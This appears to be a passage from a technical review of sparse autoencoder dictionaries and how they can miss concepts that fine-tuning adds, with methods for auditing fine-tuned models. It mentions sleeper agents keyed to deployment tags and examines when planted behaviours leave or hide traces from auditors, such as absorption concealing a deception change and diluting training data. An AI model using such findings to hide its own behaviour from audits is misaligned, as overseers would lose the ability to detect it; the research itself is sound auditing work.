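A concept can be common in the training text and still have no single feature. In Anthropic's smallest dictionary, one feature represented San Francisco. It split into two features in the middle dictionary and eleven in the largest, each for something more specific. Splitting can be useful, but it makes a change in the general concept harder to spot. If fine-tuning raised a concept's average activation by 0.5 and eleven features shared the increase equally, each would rise by about 0.045 and could rank low.

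Splitting doesn't always reflect a real division in the model. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes an artificial dataset with only two underlying clusters. A dictionary with 1,000 features achieved a lower training loss on it than the best dictionary with two. The training objective can therefore favour finer features even when there are no finer concepts.

Absorption is harder to notice, because the general feature is still in the dictionary but fails to fire on some words it should cover. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, show that it can occur when one concept always implies another. For example, any token for the word "short" also starts with S. Let g be the direction for "starts with S" and s the direction for "short", both of length one and perpendicular. The activation on "short" is then g + s. An ideal dictionary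 would fire both features on this word. But a dictionary can also give the "short" feature the decoder direction g + s and stop the general feature from firing, which still reconstructs the activation perfectly with one feature instead of two.

The dictionary can also reach this state gradually. Suppose the "short" feature takes over a share δ of the general direction, so that its decoder direction is s + δg and the general feature fires at strength 1 − δ on that word. If p₁ is the fraction of tokens with only the general concept and p₂ is the fraction with both, the average L1 penalty is:

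penalty = p₁ + p₂(2 − δ)

The penalty falls steadily as δ rises from 0 to 1, while the reconstruction stays perfect. This shows that the training objective rewards absorption in a simple case, but not that the best possible dictionary always contains it. Chanin and colleagues trained a dictionary in a toy experiment with four concepts, and it recovered all four when they occurred independently. When one concept occurred only alongside a more general one, the dictionary absorbed the general concept into the specific one.

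They found the same pattern in a Gemma Scope dictionary for Gemma 2 2B. One feature detected words starting with S fairly well, with an F1 score of 0.81 (a combined measure of false alarms and misses, where 1 is perfect). It didn't fire on "short", but a feature for that word did. The "short" feature had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the direction for "starts with S", about a fifth of the general feature's. But it fired about five times as strongly as the general feature did on other words, so it contributed a similar amount of that direction.

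To test whether this affected the model's answers, Chanin and colleagues removed the "short" feature while the model was identifying the word's first letter. This reduced the model's preference for the right answer far more than removing any other feature. When they first took the "starts with S" component out of the feature, removing the feature had little effect. The model was therefore using first-letter information that the dictionary had stored under "short".

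Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model dictionary they tested, including hundreds of public ones. They measured average rates of up to about 35% on the spelling task. Their measure uses hand-chosen thresholds and counts only cases where a single feature takes over, so it could miss many others. The rates may not carry over to concepts such as deception.

Absorption doesn't seem to be caused by rarity. *C²R* (2026) finds no significant linear correlation between absorption rate and letter frequency across the 26 letters. A comparison of ranks suggests slightly more absorption for common letters, and rare letters such as Q, J and X had rates below 10%.

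Absorption could hide a change from an auditor who checks only a general feature. Suppose a dictionary has a general feature for deception and a specific one for phishing emails, which are always deceptive. If the phishing feature has absorbed the deception direction, fine-tuning a model to write phishing emails might strengthen only the phishing feature, and an auditor who checked only the deception feature would see no increase.

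Merging is the opposite problem. A dictionary with fewer features than there are concepts can reduce reconstruction error by combining concepts that often occur together. The general harm feature in the web-text dictionary may be an example. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* cautions that the model itself might also combine these concepts, in which case the merged feature would describe the model correctly.

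### Directions that the encoder fails to select

A dictionary can have the right decoder direction for a concept, yet the feature may not activate when the concept is present. The encoder computes each feature's strength in one pass over the activation, without first calculating what the other features account for, so features with overlapping directions can mask one another.

The recipe dictionary from earlier has directions (1, 0) for Python code, (0, 1) for cooking and (−0.6, −0.8) for French text. The activation for a French comment in a Python program might combine Python at strength 2 with French at strength 1, giving (1.4, −0.8). Its dot products with the three directions are 1.4, −0.8 and −0.2, so ReLU leaves only the Python feature active. The reconstruction is (1.4, 0), with a squared error of 0.64. A search over possible codes would find (2, 0, 1), which reconstructs the activation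 perfectly with the same dictionary.

A trained encoder can use different directions from the decoder, so it could do better on this token. But *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) proves that, when sparse concepts outnumber dimensions, an encoder of this simple form can't recover every code that a separate search for each activation could, a shortfall called the amortisation gap.

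In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) measured the gap on artificial activations with known directions and strengths. With 3,072 directions in 768 dimensions, a ReLU dictionary learned the directions almost perfectly, but the correlation between its features' strengths and the true ones was 0.83. Keeping the dictionary but searching for the best code for each activation raised the correlation to 0.98. For a TopK dictionary, the same change raised it from 0.86 to 0.95.

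*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment in which replacing the encoder with a search hardly helped, because the dictionaries' directions were wrong. This is compatible with the results of Choi and colleagues, who also found little or no benefit when a dictionary had learned the directions badly, as their TopK dictionary did with 12,288 true directions. A better encoder can recover a concept only if the dictionary already has a usable direction for it. In a real language model the true directions are unknown, so it is hard to tell whether the encoder or the dictionary is responsible for a missing concept.

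Barin-Pacela and colleagues also tested combinations of concepts that had never occurred together in training. A search given the true directions still recovered the concepts well, but the sparse autoencoders did poorly. Narrow fine-tuning could cause this kind of failure by making a model combine familiar concepts in unfamiliar ways, even if the model learned no new direction.

### Concepts that fine-tuning creates or moves

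The dictionary's training data could include plenty of text about a concept but no example of how the fine-tuned model represents it. Sleeper agents, studied in earlier work, are a natural example. The original model can process a deployment tag without representing it as a reason to change its behaviour. If fine-tuning adds a direction that represents the tag this way, that direction never appears in the original model's activations, whatever the text.

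There is better evidence that fine-tuning moves existing directions than that it creates new ones. *Anchoring Refusal Direction* (2025) tracked the refusal direction in three model families as they were trained to follow instructions. The direction moved gradually throughout training, with the largest shift early on. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) compared the refusal directions of fine-tuned models with those of the instruction-tuned models they came from. The cosine similarity ranged from 0.18 to 1.00 for versions of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, and from 0.71 to 0.98 for versions of a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

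If a concept's direction shifts so that its cosine similarity with its old feature is c, that feature alone can account for at most c² of the new direction's squared length. This leaves at least about 4% unexplained at a cosine of 0.98, half at 0.71, and 97% at 0.18. Other features may account for some of the rest, but the original label would then describe only part of the concept. The old feature also receives a weaker signal, which may fall below its activation threshold.

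These cosines don't measure how much behaviour has changed. In *Safety Direction Adapter*, they were only weakly related to the drop in the models' evaluation scores. A direction computed from two averages can also change because the model now responds differently to the test requests, even if the direction for each individual concept stays the same.

One concept can move a long way while activations as a whole stay closely aligned, so Chopra's cosines of 0.96 or more after fine-tuning don't rule out a large local change. Reconstruction error could also rise without any new directions, because the encoder may fail to separate familiar directions that appear in new combinations. Morelli and colleagues infer from the rising error in CLIP that fine-tuning changed the basis of the representation, and not just how strongly features fire, but the error alone doesn't prove this.

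### How far a wider dictionary would help

A wider dictionary helps most with concepts that are present in the training activations but too rare to get their own features in a smaller dictionary. It also makes merged concepts less likely. But Anthropic's rule of thumb implies that a dictionary would need about 100 million live features to include a concept found on one token in 100 million, eight times as many as in the company's largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary. Templeton and colleagues also expect the amount of training text required to grow in proportion to the number of features, if each concept needs a fixed number of examples.

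Adding features doesn't guarantee that they will be live. Anthropic's largest dictionary has eight times as many features as its middle one, but only about four and a half times as many live ones. The concepts a dictionary still lacks also become rarer as it grows. In *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), a feature ten times further down the frequency ranking fires about 10 to 16 times less often over the middle range. Frequencies fell even faster among the rarest features, but the sample of 100,000 tokens was too small to measure these well.

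Much of the extra space in a larger dictionary also goes to concepts the smaller one already covers. According to a result cited in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), only about a third of the features in a dictionary twice the size represent new concepts. The others are more specific versions of existing ones.

Michaud and colleagues describe how a dictionary could use most of its features on one common concept and so lack many others. Some concepts, such as days of the week, may form a circle or another curved shape instead of a single direction, and a dictionary can keep reducing its loss by adding features that each cover a smaller part of the shape. In one simulation, a dictionary of 100 million features found only 3 million concepts, because most of the other features went to a single common shape. They don't know whether real dictionaries behave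 this way, and in some of their toy examples, adding features to one shape soon stopped reducing the loss.

Wider dictionaries do capture some new information. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes an experiment in which researchers added features from a large dictionary to a smaller one, choosing only features unlike any already there. This cut the smaller dictionary's reconstruction error by about 10%.

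The same review quotes a formula fitted to published dictionaries for Gemma 2 9B, where M is the number of features:

FVU ≈ 0.186 + 2.708 M^(−0.317)

The trend gives a fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) of about 31% for a dictionary of 16,384 features and 22% for one of a million. If the trend continued indefinitely, FVU would never fall below 18.6%. That limit is an extrapolation beyond the dictionaries tested, so it doesn't prove that some error can't be removed.

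A search in a wider dictionary can also look more successful than it is, because the best match improves by chance when there are more candidates. In the bird-photograph study, even untrained dictionaries scored better at matching named concepts as they grew from 128 to 4,096 features.

Widening a dictionary tends to make splitting and absorption worse. Chanin and colleagues found more absorption in wider dictionaries, and adjusting width or sparsity didn't remove it. A wider dictionary with the same kind of encoder also has an amortisation gap.

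A feature for a concept that never appears in the training activations provides no gain, however wide the dictionary is. This includes concepts that fine-tuning added later.

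## What a missing concept looks like and how to detect it

A dictionary returns a code and a reconstruction for every activation, however poor the fit, and nothing in that output marks a concept as missing. If fine-tuning adds a direction that no feature represents, the code may not change at all, the nearest existing feature may fire under a label that describes something else, or many loosely related features may each fire weakly. Any part of the direction that the features don't reconstruct goes into the reconstruction error.

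Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) point out in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* that a dictionary can express an activation only as a weighted combination of fixed directions, so it can't express a concept outside their span. But a dictionary with more features than dimensions usually spans the whole space, so in practice the limit comes from how few features fire on each token.

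### A worked example

In this invented case, a model learns false facts about baking, and training adds the same vector to its activations on all baking text. Each original activation has a length of 100. The added vector is perpendicular to it and about 22.4 long, so its squared length is 500, or 5% of the original's 10,000. The cosine between the old and new activations is 1/√1.05, or about 0.976. Chopra measured average cosines between 0.96 and 0.98 after real fine-tuning, so a change of this size is realistic.

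The dictionary has only one relevant feature, labelled "cooking instructions". Its decoder direction has a cosine of 0.3 with the added vector, so it can account for at most 0.3², or 9%, of the vector's squared length. The other 91%, or 455, has no feature. Before fine-tuning, the dictionary had a fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) of 0.20, which is a squared error of 2,000. If the unexplained part is perpendicular to the old error, the two squared errors add up. Measuring all variance from the original mean, taken to be zero, gives:

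FVU = (2,000 + 455) / (10,000 + 500) ≈ 0.234

This is a rise of about three percentage points, close to what Galichin and colleagues measured when they switched from base models to chat models. A researcher could easily mistake it for ordinary transfer loss. The calculation assumes every token comes from baking text. If only a tenth do, FVU rises to just 0.204.

The same vector could affect the features in other ways:

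| Response to the added vector | Share of its squared length explained | FVU |
|---|---|---|
| "Cooking instructions" stays below its threshold | 0% | 0.238 |
| "Cooking instructions" becomes stronger by 6.7 | 9% | 0.234 |
| Twenty loosely related features each become stronger by 4.5 | 80% | 0.200 |

In the bottom row, the dictionary has twenty mutually perpendicular features instead of the single one, each with a cosine of 0.2 to the vector. FVU stays the same, but a reader would find twenty small feature increases with no common subject. A TopK dictionary couldn't activate all twenty without dropping other features, because it keeps the number of active features fixed.

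The middle row is probably the most misleading. An increase of 6.7 on every baking token could put "cooking instructions" near the top of a ranking, and that label fits the training topic, but the autoencoder has no feature for most of the change.

### How dictionaries respond to unfamiliar inputs

Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, tested what a dictionary does with text unlike anything in its training data. They trained a 25-million-parameter character-level model on simple children's stories, then trained dictionaries on the same stories. The stories contained no typos, so the researchers tested the dictionaries by misspelling a growing share of the words. At the sixth of the model's eight layers, text with a typo in every word activated nearly 30% more distinct features than the clean version. Reconstruction error also rose.

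They combined the two signals in an "energy score":

energy(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² / s + Σᵢ fᵢ log[(1 − pᵢ) / pᵢ]

Here s is the median squared error on the training text, fᵢ is the strength of feature i, and pᵢ is the share of training examples on which that feature fires. A feature that fires on half of them adds nothing to the score, while one that fires on one in 10,000 adds about 9.2 times its strength. The score is therefore high when the reconstruction is poor or when normally rare features fire strongly. Stories with typos in half of their words scored 568.7 on average, against 527.9 for the same stories without typos. With typos in a fifth of the words, the scores overlapped heavily with those of the training text, so the score would be a weak test for a single passage.

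Suresh and colleagues also found more active features in Llama 3.1 8B when they added typos to exam questions, so the effect isn't limited to toy models. They used only dictionaries trained with an L1 penalty, because the number of active features has to be free to vary. Some of the increase may reflect the greater variety of character sequences in misspelled text. The experiments changed only the text, whereas a fine-tuned model can process familiar text in a new way.

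An experiment with images comes closer to a missing concept, because the researchers deliberately removed one. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained some dictionaries on an image model's vectors for ten classes of photographs, and others with one class, a fish called the tench, left out. They looked for the features that best picked out tench photographs, counting a photograph as picked out only if every chosen feature fired on it.

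When the training data included tench, a single feature in a TopK dictionary detected it with an F1 score of 0.98. Without tench in the data, the best combination of features scored 0.80. For ReLU dictionaries, the score fell from 0.87 to 0.74. Of the photographs the ReLU combination selected, 94% showed tench, but it found only 61% of the tench photographs. Results for the other nine classes hardly changed. Features learned from other concepts can detect some examples of a missing one, so a partial match is poor evidence that a concept has its own feature. Tench was the easiest class to separate from the rest, so detection might be worse for a subtler concept.

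The same study compared feature combinations with a linear classifier trained on the image model's original vectors. The classifier had an F1 score of 0.998, while the best combinations reached 0.897 for TopK dictionaries and 0.752 for ReLU ones. The information was almost perfectly accessible from the vectors but much harder to recover from the features. Zhang and colleagues caution that the supervision was unequal. The classifier could use the class labels to fit a weight to each of the 768 vector entries, and they scored it on its own training data, so the real gap is probably smaller.

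*Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a model of particle-detector data. A linear probe (a simple classifier trained on activations) predicted errors in a particle's estimated direction with a score of 0.925, where 0.5 is chance. But no single feature passed the paper's tests for the same property.

### Comparing errors on matched tokens

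If fine-tuning added a concept that the dictionary lacks, reconstruction error should rise more on text from the fine-tuning domain than on other text. With E for the average squared error, the check is:

excess error = [E(fine-tuned, domain) − E(original, domain)] − [E(fine-tuned, general) − E(original, general)]

The excess error combines the four measurements that separate the text shift from the model shift, and leaves only the error that appears when the fine-tuned model reads domain text. If the error on general text stays the same in the baking example, the excess is 455, or 23% of the old error. FVU rises by only 17% of its old value, because the added vector also increases the variance in the denominator.

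The general tokens should resemble the domain tokens in frequency, position in the text and activation norm. Otherwise a few tokens with very large norms could determine the result. The check still misses a new concept that a combination of existing features can reconstruct, as in the bottom row of the table.

Blasi Núñez and colleagues provide evidence that activations can move a long way with little effect on reconstruction. They used natural language autoencoders, which rebuild each activation from a written description of it. They applied autoencoders made for four original models to 20 Taboo copies of each model. In the table, a shift of 1 equals the typical spread between neutral prompts in the original model.

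| Model | Median shift, neutral prompts | Median shift, Taboo prompts | Mean change in variance explained, Taboo prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.088 | 0.300 | +0.101 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.097 | 0.263 | −0.019 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.101 | 0.516 | −0.045 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.177 | 0.720 | −0.309 |

In every model, the shift was several times larger on prompts about the game, which supports testing on domain text. But reconstruction got clearly worse only in Llama, and it improved in Qwen. A written description isn't a sparse code, so these figures may not apply to dictionaries, but they give a sense of scale. In similar units, the vector in the baking example would be a shift of only 0.05.

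Excess error can also come from the topic or style of the fine-tuning data. The control, as in Vetter and colleagues' rankings, is a second copy of the model trained on ordinary answers, here correct recipes in the same format. Only excess error above the level in this copy would be a sign of the false facts.

### Measuring how much of the change the dictionary explains

Another check looks at the difference between the two models' activations on the same token, x′ − x. *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* (2024) explains why putting this difference straight through the encoder and reading off the features is misleading. Difference vectors are much shorter than the activations on which the encoder was trained. Subtraction also removes components that are present in every activation, and scaling the vector up doesn't bring them back. The usual encoders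 also can't give a feature a negative strength, so they can't represent a feature that fine-tuning weakened.

It is safer to encode the two activations separately and subtract their reconstructions:

explained share = 1 − average ‖(x′ − x) − (x̂′ − x̂)‖² / average ‖x′ − x‖²

In the baking example, this gives 9%. The explained ratio that Galichin and colleagues used would be much less informative here, because its value of 4.9 (2,455/500) would come mostly from error that was there before fine-tuning.

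The explained share can be low even when no concept is missing, because a small shift may push several features across their thresholds and change the reconstruction. If the shift had a squared length of 500, and the errors before and after fine-tuning each had a squared length of 2,000 but pointed in unrelated directions, the change in error would have a squared length of 4,000. That is eight times the squared length of the shift, so the explained share would be −700%.

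As a control, researchers can move the original model's activations by the same distance along the decoder direction of an existing feature. The dictionary should explain most of this change. If it doesn't, its encoder is too unstable for the check to work at this scale. The dictionary may also reconstruct a change from features whose labels have little to do with it, so a high explained share isn't conclusive.

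### Probing the error alone

FVU averages over thousands of directions, so it can hide a change concentrated in one. To look for that direction, researchers can train a linear probe on the error vectors, x − x̂, to distinguish tokens with the suspected concept from tokens without it, then test the probe on new text.

If the old squared error of 2,000 were spread evenly across a model's 4,096 dimensions, its typical size along any one direction would be 0.7. The unexplained part of the added vector is 21.3 long, about 30 times as large, so a probe could find it easily even though FVU hardly changed. Real errors are not spread evenly, so the contrast would usually be less extreme.

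A probe can find a concept in the autoencoder's reconstruction error even when the dictionary has a feature for it. An L1 penalty shrinks every feature's activation, which leaves part of each represented concept in the error. The probe might also be detecting the topic of the text rather than the concept. Researchers can check for this by training the same kind of probe on the original model's errors, using the same text. If that probe does equally well, the result isn't evidence that fine-tuning added anything.

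A probe on the reconstructions is also a useful comparison. If it succeeds, the features already carry the information, even if no single feature represents it. Lamsiyah and colleagues warn against treating an inactive feature as proof that the information is absent, because splitting and absorption can place it in other features. They also recommend giving the compared probes the same information, which here means the same examples and labels. With 4,096 entries and only a few hundred examples, a probe can fit almost any labels, so researchers should also run it with the labels shuffled.

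The main limitation is that someone has to suspect the concept to label the examples. A variant avoids this by training the probe to tell which of the two models produced each error vector. It can detect an unexpected change, but it may also respond to a harmless change in style. The copy trained on ordinary answers is again the right control.

### Planting a concept on purpose

A negative result from any of these checks means little unless researchers know how large a gap the check can detect. They can measure this by choosing a direction that the dictionary represents badly, adding it to the original model's activations on selected tokens, and repeating the check at several strengths. In the baking example, adding a vector with 1% of the activation's squared length would raise FVU from 0.20 to 0.207, and adding one with 20% would raise it to 0.318. A probe might detect the vector at the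 lower strength, while the error check might detect it only at the higher one.

The matching control is to plant the decoder direction of an existing feature. That feature should fire, and little of the planted vector should end up in the reconstruction error. If the feature doesn't fire, the problem is in the encoder or the threshold, and the result of planting a direction that has no feature would be hard to interpret.

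Planting a vector is a simplified test because real fine-tuning may change a concept's representation differently in different contexts, and some of the change may reinforce or cancel what the model already computes. Researchers can make the test more realistic by fine-tuning a copy of the model on an invented concept, but this requires a training run, and they no longer know the exact direction in advance. In the tench experiment, researchers instead withheld a concept from the dictionary and left the image model unchanged.

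### Reading the change without a dictionary

The checks so far can reveal that something is missing, but they don't name it. Minder and colleagues' activation difference lens, which they present in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, interprets the change in activations directly. It needs both models but no dictionary and no fine-tuning data:

1. Run both models on 10,000 passages of ordinary text and record the middle layer's activations for the first five tokens.
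2. Subtract the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's, and average the differences separately for each of the five positions.
3. Turn each average into a ranked list of tokens. One method, the logit lens, applies the model's own output layer to the vector. Another, Patchscope, inserts the vector into a prompt that makes the model repeat tokens, and records which token comes next.
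4. Add each average to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answers 20 unrelated prompts, at the highest strength that leaves the answers coherent.

Averaging over many passages cancels much of what is particular to each passage and leaves what fine-tuning adds to all of them, including any part that a dictionary would have left in its reconstruction error.

For a copy of Gemma 3 1B trained on the false baking facts, Patchscope returned "Culinary" and the Korean words for "art" and "science". When the researchers steered the model with the difference and asked it for a joke about a barista and a physicist, it began a cake recipe instead. Across the 33 models, 20% to 80% of the top 20 tokens were relevant to the training, depending on the model and the type of training.

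Minder and colleagues then gave these results to an agent based on GPT-5, which could also send both models up to five prompts. Another model graded the agent's description of the fine-tuning from 1 to 5. The agent scored at least 2 for 91% of the models and at least 4 for 30%. An agent with 50 prompts but no lens scored at least 2 for 39% and at least 4 for 1%. Without any prompts, the agent with the lens still scored at least 2 for 82% of the models. For the models trained on false facts, a 2 required only the right topic, so the agent could reach that score without working out what the model had learned. It scored 3 for the baking model, whose training it described as technical culinary instruction.

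Blasi Núñez and colleagues reran the comparison on three versions of Qwen2.5-7B trained on harmful medical, financial or sports advice. The average grade was 3.55 with the lens, 2.67 with natural language autoencoders, and 1.80 for an agent that could only query the models.

The lens works partly because this kind of training is narrow. When every training example concerns the same subject, a model can reduce its loss by representing that subject all the time. Minder and colleagues tested this explanation by computing the average difference between the fine-tuned and original models' activations, then replacing the fine-tuned model's activation along that direction with the original model's. This made predictions on the fine-tuning data worse in all three models tested. It improved predictions on ordinary text in two of the three, as expected if the models had overfitted.

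They therefore warn that model organisms may be unrealistically easy to read. Broad chat training left little or no trace of this kind. Adding 4,000 passages of ordinary text to 40,000 fine-tuning documents weakened the traces substantially, and with equal amounts of each, no agent averaged above 2. One model also learned the false facts less well when ordinary text was mixed in. *How to train your model organism* (2026) uses the lens to test how realistic a model organism is, scoring it lower if more of the top tokens relate to its planted behaviour.

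Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, found that mixing unrelated data into the training set doesn't reliably hide a behaviour. They trained 61 small models with harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, and matched models with the same quirk on how often they showed it. They then tried to identify the quirks using activation oracles, which are models trained to describe activations in words. In eight comparisons, mixing in an equal amount of unrelated data made the quirk much harder to identify in two, much easier in two, and made little difference in four. How easily the quirk could be identified also depended on the training method, the data and the original model. A success rate from one set of model organisms may therefore not hold for another.

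The lens also has limits. Its token lists are another fixed vocabulary, although the steered text is not. A shift that occurs on one token in a thousand contributes only a thousandth of its length to the average. More generally, the lens can miss a hidden behaviour that leaves no trace on ordinary text, as Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) found in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*.

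A dictionary has the same difficulty with unrelated prompts. Szablewski and colleagues ranked the features of a Gemma Scope 2 dictionary by how much their activations rose on 50 general prompts, and had a model judge which labels related to the quirk. To estimate how many matches would occur by chance, they applied each quirk's judge to models with a different quirk. The dictionary produced so little signal above this level that they left it out of their main results. It may still have contained the relevant concepts, since a feature for Italian food could exist but not fire on a prompt about something else.

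## Adding features from domain text

If a dictionary seems to lack a concept, researchers with text from the relevant domain can try to add it. The methods differ mainly in how much of the original dictionary they change:

| Method | What researchers train | What stays fixed | Text used in experiments | Do old labels survive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continued training | Every weight | Only the feature numbers | 1 million to 1 billion tokens | Probably after a short run, doubtful after a long one |
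| Domain text in the training mix | A new dictionary | Nothing | General text plus domain text | No |
| Domain text alone | A new dictionary | Nothing | 1 to 50 million tokens | No |
| Add-on dictionary for the error | New features only | The whole original dictionary | 1 million to 1 billion tokens | Yes |
| Specialised dictionary | Every weight | Only the feature numbers | 8 to 14 million retrieved tokens | They need checking |
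| Realigned decoder | Decoder directions | The encoder | About 2,000 activations | Features fire as before, but their directions change |

The choice of model to process the text also matters, because the original model's activations can't yield a feature for something only the fine-tuned model represents. Most experiments on these methods used models without narrow fine-tuning, so they show how well a dictionary can adapt to new text but not to a changed model.

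### Continuing to train the whole dictionary

In the study that swapped dictionaries between base and chat models, researchers also further trained the base-model dictionary for Mistral-7B on 5 million tokens processed by the chat model. The updated dictionary reconstructed the chat model's activations about as well as one trained from scratch on 800 million tokens, and used fewer features per token.

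This was a fairly easy case, because the original dictionary had failed mainly on tokens with very large norms. The researchers used general text and didn't check whether the features were still easy to interpret. Their result is weak evidence that 5 million tokens are enough to learn new concepts.

Further training on domain text may not add features to a dictionary. The blog post *domain specific saes* describes further training a Gemma 2B dictionary on textbooks in single subjects, with 1 to 10 million tokens per subject. Reconstruction improved, but the encoder hardly changed, and each feature still fired most strongly on the same passages as before. The old labels still applied, but the dictionary had gained essentially no new features.

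Longer training, by contrast, can change a dictionary so much that we can't assume its old labels still hold. In *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025) trained a whole dictionary further on 1 billion tokens of chemistry text. Its fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) fell from 43% to 16% on chemistry text but rose from 28% to 55% on general text.

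Continued training is nevertheless standard for some published dictionaries. Those for the chat versions of Gemma 3, for example, were trained further on replies that the chat models wrote to prompts from public datasets. McDougall and colleagues report that starting from existing dictionaries sped up training and helped stabilise the number of active features.

### Changing the training text

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a collection of preliminary findings, reports that even the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary had few features specific to biological weapons. The most relevant concerned resources for making dangerous or illegal things in general. Researchers then added synthetic text about the subject to the training mix. In the new dictionary, the feature that best predicted harmful prompts was specific to biological weapons.

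Adding domain text makes a concept more frequent, which raises p in the formula for a feature's value, p(a² − λ). Suppose a concept occurs on one token in 100 million in general text and on one in 1,000 in domain text. If domain text makes up 1% of the mix, the concept's frequency rises to about one token in 100,000, and a feature for it reduces the loss 1,000 times as much. However, the method produces a new dictionary, so the old labels no longer apply.

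*Resurrecting the Salmon* trained its medical dictionaries entirely on medical questions and answers, about 50 million tokens in total. They explained 15–20% more variance on medical text than Gemma Scope did. They also left less error that a linear function of the activation could predict, which suggests that they missed fewer concepts with a simple direction. One of their features fired on infectious mononucleosis, while the Gemma Scope examples included features for the word "often" and the articles "a" and "an".

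### An add-on dictionary for the error

Koriagin and colleagues' own method, SAE Boost, leaves the original dictionary unchanged and trains a small one to predict its reconstruction error:

e = x − x̂

ê = D₂σ(E₂x + b₂)

final reconstruction = x̂ + ê

The add-on's encoder takes the activation x as input, but the add-on is trained to predict the error e. Its loss is the squared difference between e and its prediction ê, plus the usual sparsity penalty. The decoder has no offset, so the add-on contributes nothing when none of its features fire.

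Suppose the recipe example had a third dimension, which a fine-tuned model uses for a false belief about baking. The original dictionary's three directions all have a zero there. For a token with the activation (2, 0.3, 1.2), the method works as follows:

1. The original encoder produces the code (2, 0.3, 0), as before, and the decoder returns x̂ = (2, 0.3, 0).
2. The error is e = (0, 0, 1.2), with a squared length of 1.44.
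3. The add-on has one feature, whose encoder and decoder directions are both (0, 0, 1), with an encoder offset of −0.2. Its strength is 1.2 − 0.2 = 1, so ê = (0, 0, 1).
4. The final reconstruction is (2, 0.3, 1), and the squared error falls to 0.04.

If the third entry were only 0.1, the new feature wouldn't fire and the reconstruction would stay the same. The add-on doesn't change the original code, so the old labels still apply. Someone still has to work out a label for the new feature from the passages on which it fires.

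Koriagin and colleagues tested the method on Qwen2.5-7B, with a dictionary they had trained on educational web pages, and on Llama-3.1-8B, with a public Llama Scope dictionary. Each add-on had 1,024 features, with about five active per token, and was trained on 1 billion tokens from one domain. The table gives the FVU on text from that domain.

| Domain | Qwen, original | Qwen, with add-on | Llama, original | Llama, with add-on |
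|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 0.429 | 0.284 | 0.449 | 0.298 |
| Russian | 0.545 | 0.275 | 0.343 | 0.287 |
| UN debates | 0.307 | 0.226 | 0.332 | 0.244 |

Explained variance on general text changed by less than 1%. Three add-ons also worked when switched on together, and Qwen's fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) on UN debates was then 0.230.

The add-on's main advantage over other methods is that it interferes less with the original dictionary. Koriagin and colleagues also tried adding 1,024 features directly to the original dictionary and training only the new features. This gave a slightly lower FVU on Russian (0.259) than the add-on, but it used 71 active features per token, compared with 62 for the add-on, and did slightly worse on general text.

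The add-on's features seem to be new. One fired on oxygen in chemical contexts, while the most similar original features concerned numerical thresholds, people's names and phrases about risk. In an automatic test of how well descriptions predict where features fire, the chemistry features scored 0.75 on chemistry text, compared with 0.67 for the original features on general text.

The amount of text needed could be a serious obstacle. Add-ons trained on fewer than 100 million tokens reduced the variance explained on general text by up to 31%, and this interference became negligible only after about 200 million. One of OpenAI's bad-advice datasets has 6,000 examples, which at perhaps 300 tokens each would total only 1.8 million tokens. Researchers could have the fine-tuned model write more text, but it would cover only what the model happens to write about.

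The results in *domain specific saes* are more encouraging, since its add-ons were trained on only 1 to 10 million tokens. Their features were rarer in web text than those from the other methods and less like the original dictionary's. Two people also compared 100 random features from a mathematics add-on with 100 from a small dictionary trained on mathematics alone, without knowing which was which, and rated the add-on's features more specific to mathematics on average. The add-ons did slightly worse at preserving the model's predictions. A few million tokens may therefore be enough to find useful features, at least if researchers switch the add-on off for general text.

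### Specialised dictionaries for rare concepts

Muhamed and colleagues designed their specialised dictionaries for cases where researchers have only a little domain text. They use that text to retrieve similar passages from a large general collection, then train an existing dictionary further on those passages. In the physics experiment, they used 9,200 tokens from physics papers to retrieve 13.9 million tokens of web text.

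Retrieving passages by similarity of meaning worked better than retrieving them by keywords, especially when the test text was physics instructions instead of papers. Results improved slightly more when the researchers re-ranked the passages by how much they estimated training on each one would reduce the dictionary's loss on the seed. Training repeatedly on the seed itself improved results on papers but made them worse on instructions, which suggests that the dictionary was fitting the format of the papers.

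Muhamed and colleagues also tried a loss that gives more weight to badly reconstructed examples. If Lᵢ is the ordinary loss on example i in a batch of N, the tilted loss is:

L(t) = (1/t) log[(1/N) Σᵢ exp(tLᵢ)]

As t approaches zero, this becomes the ordinary average, and as t grows, it approaches the largest single loss. Suppose 99 examples have a loss of 1 and one rare example has a loss of 5. The rare example gets 1% of the weight in the ordinary average, 36% when t = 1, and almost all of it when t = 10.

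With the tilted loss, the dictionary's features covered a greater share of rare physics words. Their descriptions were also better at predicting when the features fired than those from a dictionary trained further on general web text. Specialised dictionaries trained with the ordinary loss showed no such improvement over that baseline, though they preserved the model's predictions better. The tilted loss favours broader features, which are better for detecting a concept but less precise for controlling it. It could also give too much weight to tokens with very large norms, which have high losses for reasons unrelated to rare concepts.

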